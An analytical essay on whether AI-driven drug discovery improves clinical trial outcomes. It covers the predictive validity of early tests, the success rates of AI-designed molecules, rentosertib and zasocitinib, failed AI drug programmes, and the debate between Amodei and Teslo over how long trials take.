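Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the correlation for all the work before Phase 1 from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per drug entering trials. Yet some biologists regard those two values as much the same, and telling them apart with confidence would take a sample of hundreds. The paper's historical example is antibiotics, where testing a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 was more productive than testing about ten million against isolated targets around 2000. The comparison is not quite fair, because in 1930 the easiest discoveries had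 not yet been made. Hepatitis C is a clearer example. Research on drugs that attack the virus directly was impractical until scientists found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average quality of the tests in use fell, even as biology advanced, because researchers stopped using the best tests once those had led to good drugs. Good laboratory models of stomach acid led to safe and effective drugs, the drugs became cheap, and companies stopped looking for new ones. Cancer cell lines led to few very good drugs, so researchers kept using them for decades.

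This explanation fits the history well but is hard to check. Companies don't give rejected candidates to people, so they never learn which would have worked, and nobody can measure the correlation across a representative sample. The model also depends on good candidates being rare, so it is less relevant once a drug has reached Phase 1.

### Prediction and the demand for trials

Better prediction could make companies want more trials or fewer. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl show this in *Superhuman science* (2023), which models innovation as a costly search in several stages. In their model, AI predicts which candidates are most promising, and the company decides which to send to the next test.

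Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial costs a company $10 million and a success is worth $100 million. If each of 100 candidates has an 8% chance of success, none is worth testing. If AI can separate them into 50 with a 14% chance and 50 with a 2% chance, the company tests the first 50 and expects seven successes.

Now suppose each candidate has a 12% chance. Without AI, the company tests all 100 and expects 12 successes. If AI separates them into 50 with a 20% chance and 50 with a 4% chance, the company tests only the first 50 and expects 10. Its expected profit rises from $200 million to $500 million, but patients get two fewer drugs unless it spends some of the savings on further candidates.

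*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, a related paper by the same three economists, finds that companies may not realise the gains from better hypotheses unless they invest significantly in testing. Together, the two papers make the chain view more precise. Better early-stage research can reduce the work at a later stage by sending it fewer bad candidates, or add to it by making more candidates worth testing.

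### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the most widely cited count of AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials in 2024. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that by the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 had succeeded. That is 88%, compared with a historical industry rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase 2 about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate, but only about ten molecules had got that far. With four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

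*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps people with the disease. On this reading, AI has become good at designing molecules that pass Phase 1 but not yet at choosing targets. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, give AI less credit for the Phase 1 results, because most AI programmes have used familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

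A lasting gain in Phase 1 success rates would be useful even if Phase 2 didn't improve. If 88% of drugs passed Phase 1 instead of 54% and nothing else changed, Paul and colleagues' estimate of the cost per approval would fall by about 18%.

More recent data are still too few to settle the matter. A 2026 conference abstract, described in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and only eight Phase 2. It would take about 50 completed Phase 2 programmes to distinguish reliably between a 40% success rate and a 60% one.

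### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best test of AI's ability to choose a drug target. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. AI chose the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took roughly 18 months to get from the search for a target to a candidate ready for the last tests before human trials.

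AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) describes the first trial in patients. For 12 weeks, 17 people took a placebo and three groups of 18 people each took the drug, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98 ml in the patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20 ml in the placebo group.

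The difference of 119 ml is encouraging, but the groups were very small. The 95% confidence interval ran from 11 to 186 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these figures gives an interval for the difference of about −10 to 250 ml, which just includes zero. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three, and picking the best result tends to exaggerate the effect. Seven of its 18 patients had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

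A Phase 3 trial should give a much better answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial in July, and the first patient received a dose in September. The plan is for 320 patients to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Respiratory Therapy reports that 47 centres in China will take part and that the main measure will be the yearly decline in lung capacity. The trial's registry entry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

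Insilico says it reaches a candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. That would cut the total time by one to three years. The Phase 3 trial alone will take about three years.

### Dropped programmes and the first Phase 3 results

Several early AI drugs have failed or lost their funding. The table draws mainly on IntuitionLabs, a consultancy.

| Drug | Company | Condition | Outcome |
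|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Entered trials in 2020; dropped in 2022 |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Safe in a trial of 91 adults, but missed its goals for itch and inflammation in 2023 |
| EXS21546 | Exscientia | Cancer | Stopped in 2023 because the company doubted that any dose would be both safe and effective |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Dropped in 2025 |
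| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Stopped in 2025 after two deaths related to treatment |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | Motor neurone disease (ALS) | Missed its main efficacy goal; a marker of nerve damage rose instead of falling |

DSP-1181 is the clearest example of fast early research that produced no medicine. Its exploratory research took less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about 4.5 years. REC-994 is harder to judge. Half the patients on the high dose had smaller lesions, compared with 28% on placebo, but *AI in Drug Discovery* describes its efficacy as limited. Failures alone can't show that AI drugs do worse than others, because more than 90% of ordinary drugs that enter trials also fail.

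By mid-November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda bought. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. In another trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14% on an existing drug of the same type. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that a decision is expected in mid-March 2027.

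People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both physics-based simulations and machine learning, and its head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The target, a protein called TYK2, was already well known. An approval would therefore be good evidence that computers can help design an excellent molecule, but little evidence about whether AI can choose targets. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI, also acts on a known target. It is in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

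### Amodei and Teslo on the length of trials

The cost formula treats the length and price of each trial as fixed, but Dario Amodei expects better drugs to change those too. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials might take one year as AI gets better at designing drugs. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that trials are slow in large part because drugs that barely work need huge studies to evaluate. When something works very well, regulators approve it faster, as they did with the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19.

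The statistics support part of this. By a standard formula, a trial needs to observe about 250 fractures to reliably detect a 30% cut in fracture risk. If the drug cuts the risk by 60%, fewer than 40 are enough. A drug with twice the effect could therefore need a trial less than a sixth of the size, or a much shorter one.

Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that Amodei has confused the chance that a drug passes its trial with the time the trial takes. Researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals. Patients' bodies still need time to respond to the drug and to develop side effects. Companies can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, but Teslo doesn't think this is a general solution.

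Zasocitinib gives both of them some support. About 70% of patients responded to the drug and 12% to placebo, so 20 patients in each group would usually have been enough to show that it works. Takeda's Phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients. Large trials have other purposes, such as finding rarer side effects. A company needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so about seven years will have passed before the FDA decides. That is shorter than the nine years in Paul and colleagues' figures for animal tests, trials and review, but much longer than one year.

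### The case of osteoporosis

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, and drugs that work in them usually work in people. As a result, 84% of osteoporosis drugs pass Phase 3, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials, which suggests that good predictions alone are not enough to make companies rush to develop drugs.

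Teslo blames the cost of Phase 3. Fractures are fairly rare even in people at high risk, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Dividing that cost by a success rate of 84% gives $600 million to $1.2 billion per success for this stage alone. With Paul and colleagues' average cost of $150 million and BIO's success rate of 58%, the figure is about $260 million. Even an excellent early test can't offset the expense of a Phase 3 trial that costs several times the average.

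The lack of investment has another explanation, which Scannell and Bosley's account would predict. The good rat model has already led to effective drugs, several of which are now cheap generics. A new drug would have to beat those, and because it would probably be only a little better, its trial would have to be very large. Osteoporosis may therefore lack investment as much because good tests have already produced effective drugs as because trials are expensive.

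Teslo's evidence from cancer has less of this weakness. The FDA accepts short-term substitute measures in about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. A 2015 study found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. It estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways, but the results suggest that shortening trials, which come late in development, can lead companies to do more early-stage research.

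Teslo also argues that AI can't reach near-certainty without much more data from people, because most systems learn mainly from cells and animals. Small early trials supply such data, so the pace of trials limits how fast AI can improve. Australia lets most early trials begin after an ethics committee approves them, with only a notice to the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that this gets drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

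AI can help validate substitute measures too, but rules and incentives may still determine how quickly those measures are accepted. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as a stand-in for fractures. Teslo attributes the delay to scattered data, poor funding and an opaque approval process rather than a gap in the science.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Amodei's view would gain support if trials of very effective drugs were much shorter than trials of ordinary drugs for the same disease under the same regulator. Comparing different diseases would be misleading because a skin condition can clear in 16 weeks, whereas a fracture may take years to happen. His view would gain more support if regulators began to accept trials with far fewer patients for drugs with large effects, including as evidence of safety.

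Teslo's view would gain support if Phase 2 success rates rose but the time from first dose to approval stayed the same. It would also gain support if a rule change shortened trials for all drugs, whether or not AI had designed them. A third sign would be AI companies concentrating on diseases where trials give quick results, such as some cancers, and not pursuing promising candidates for ageing and osteoporosis.
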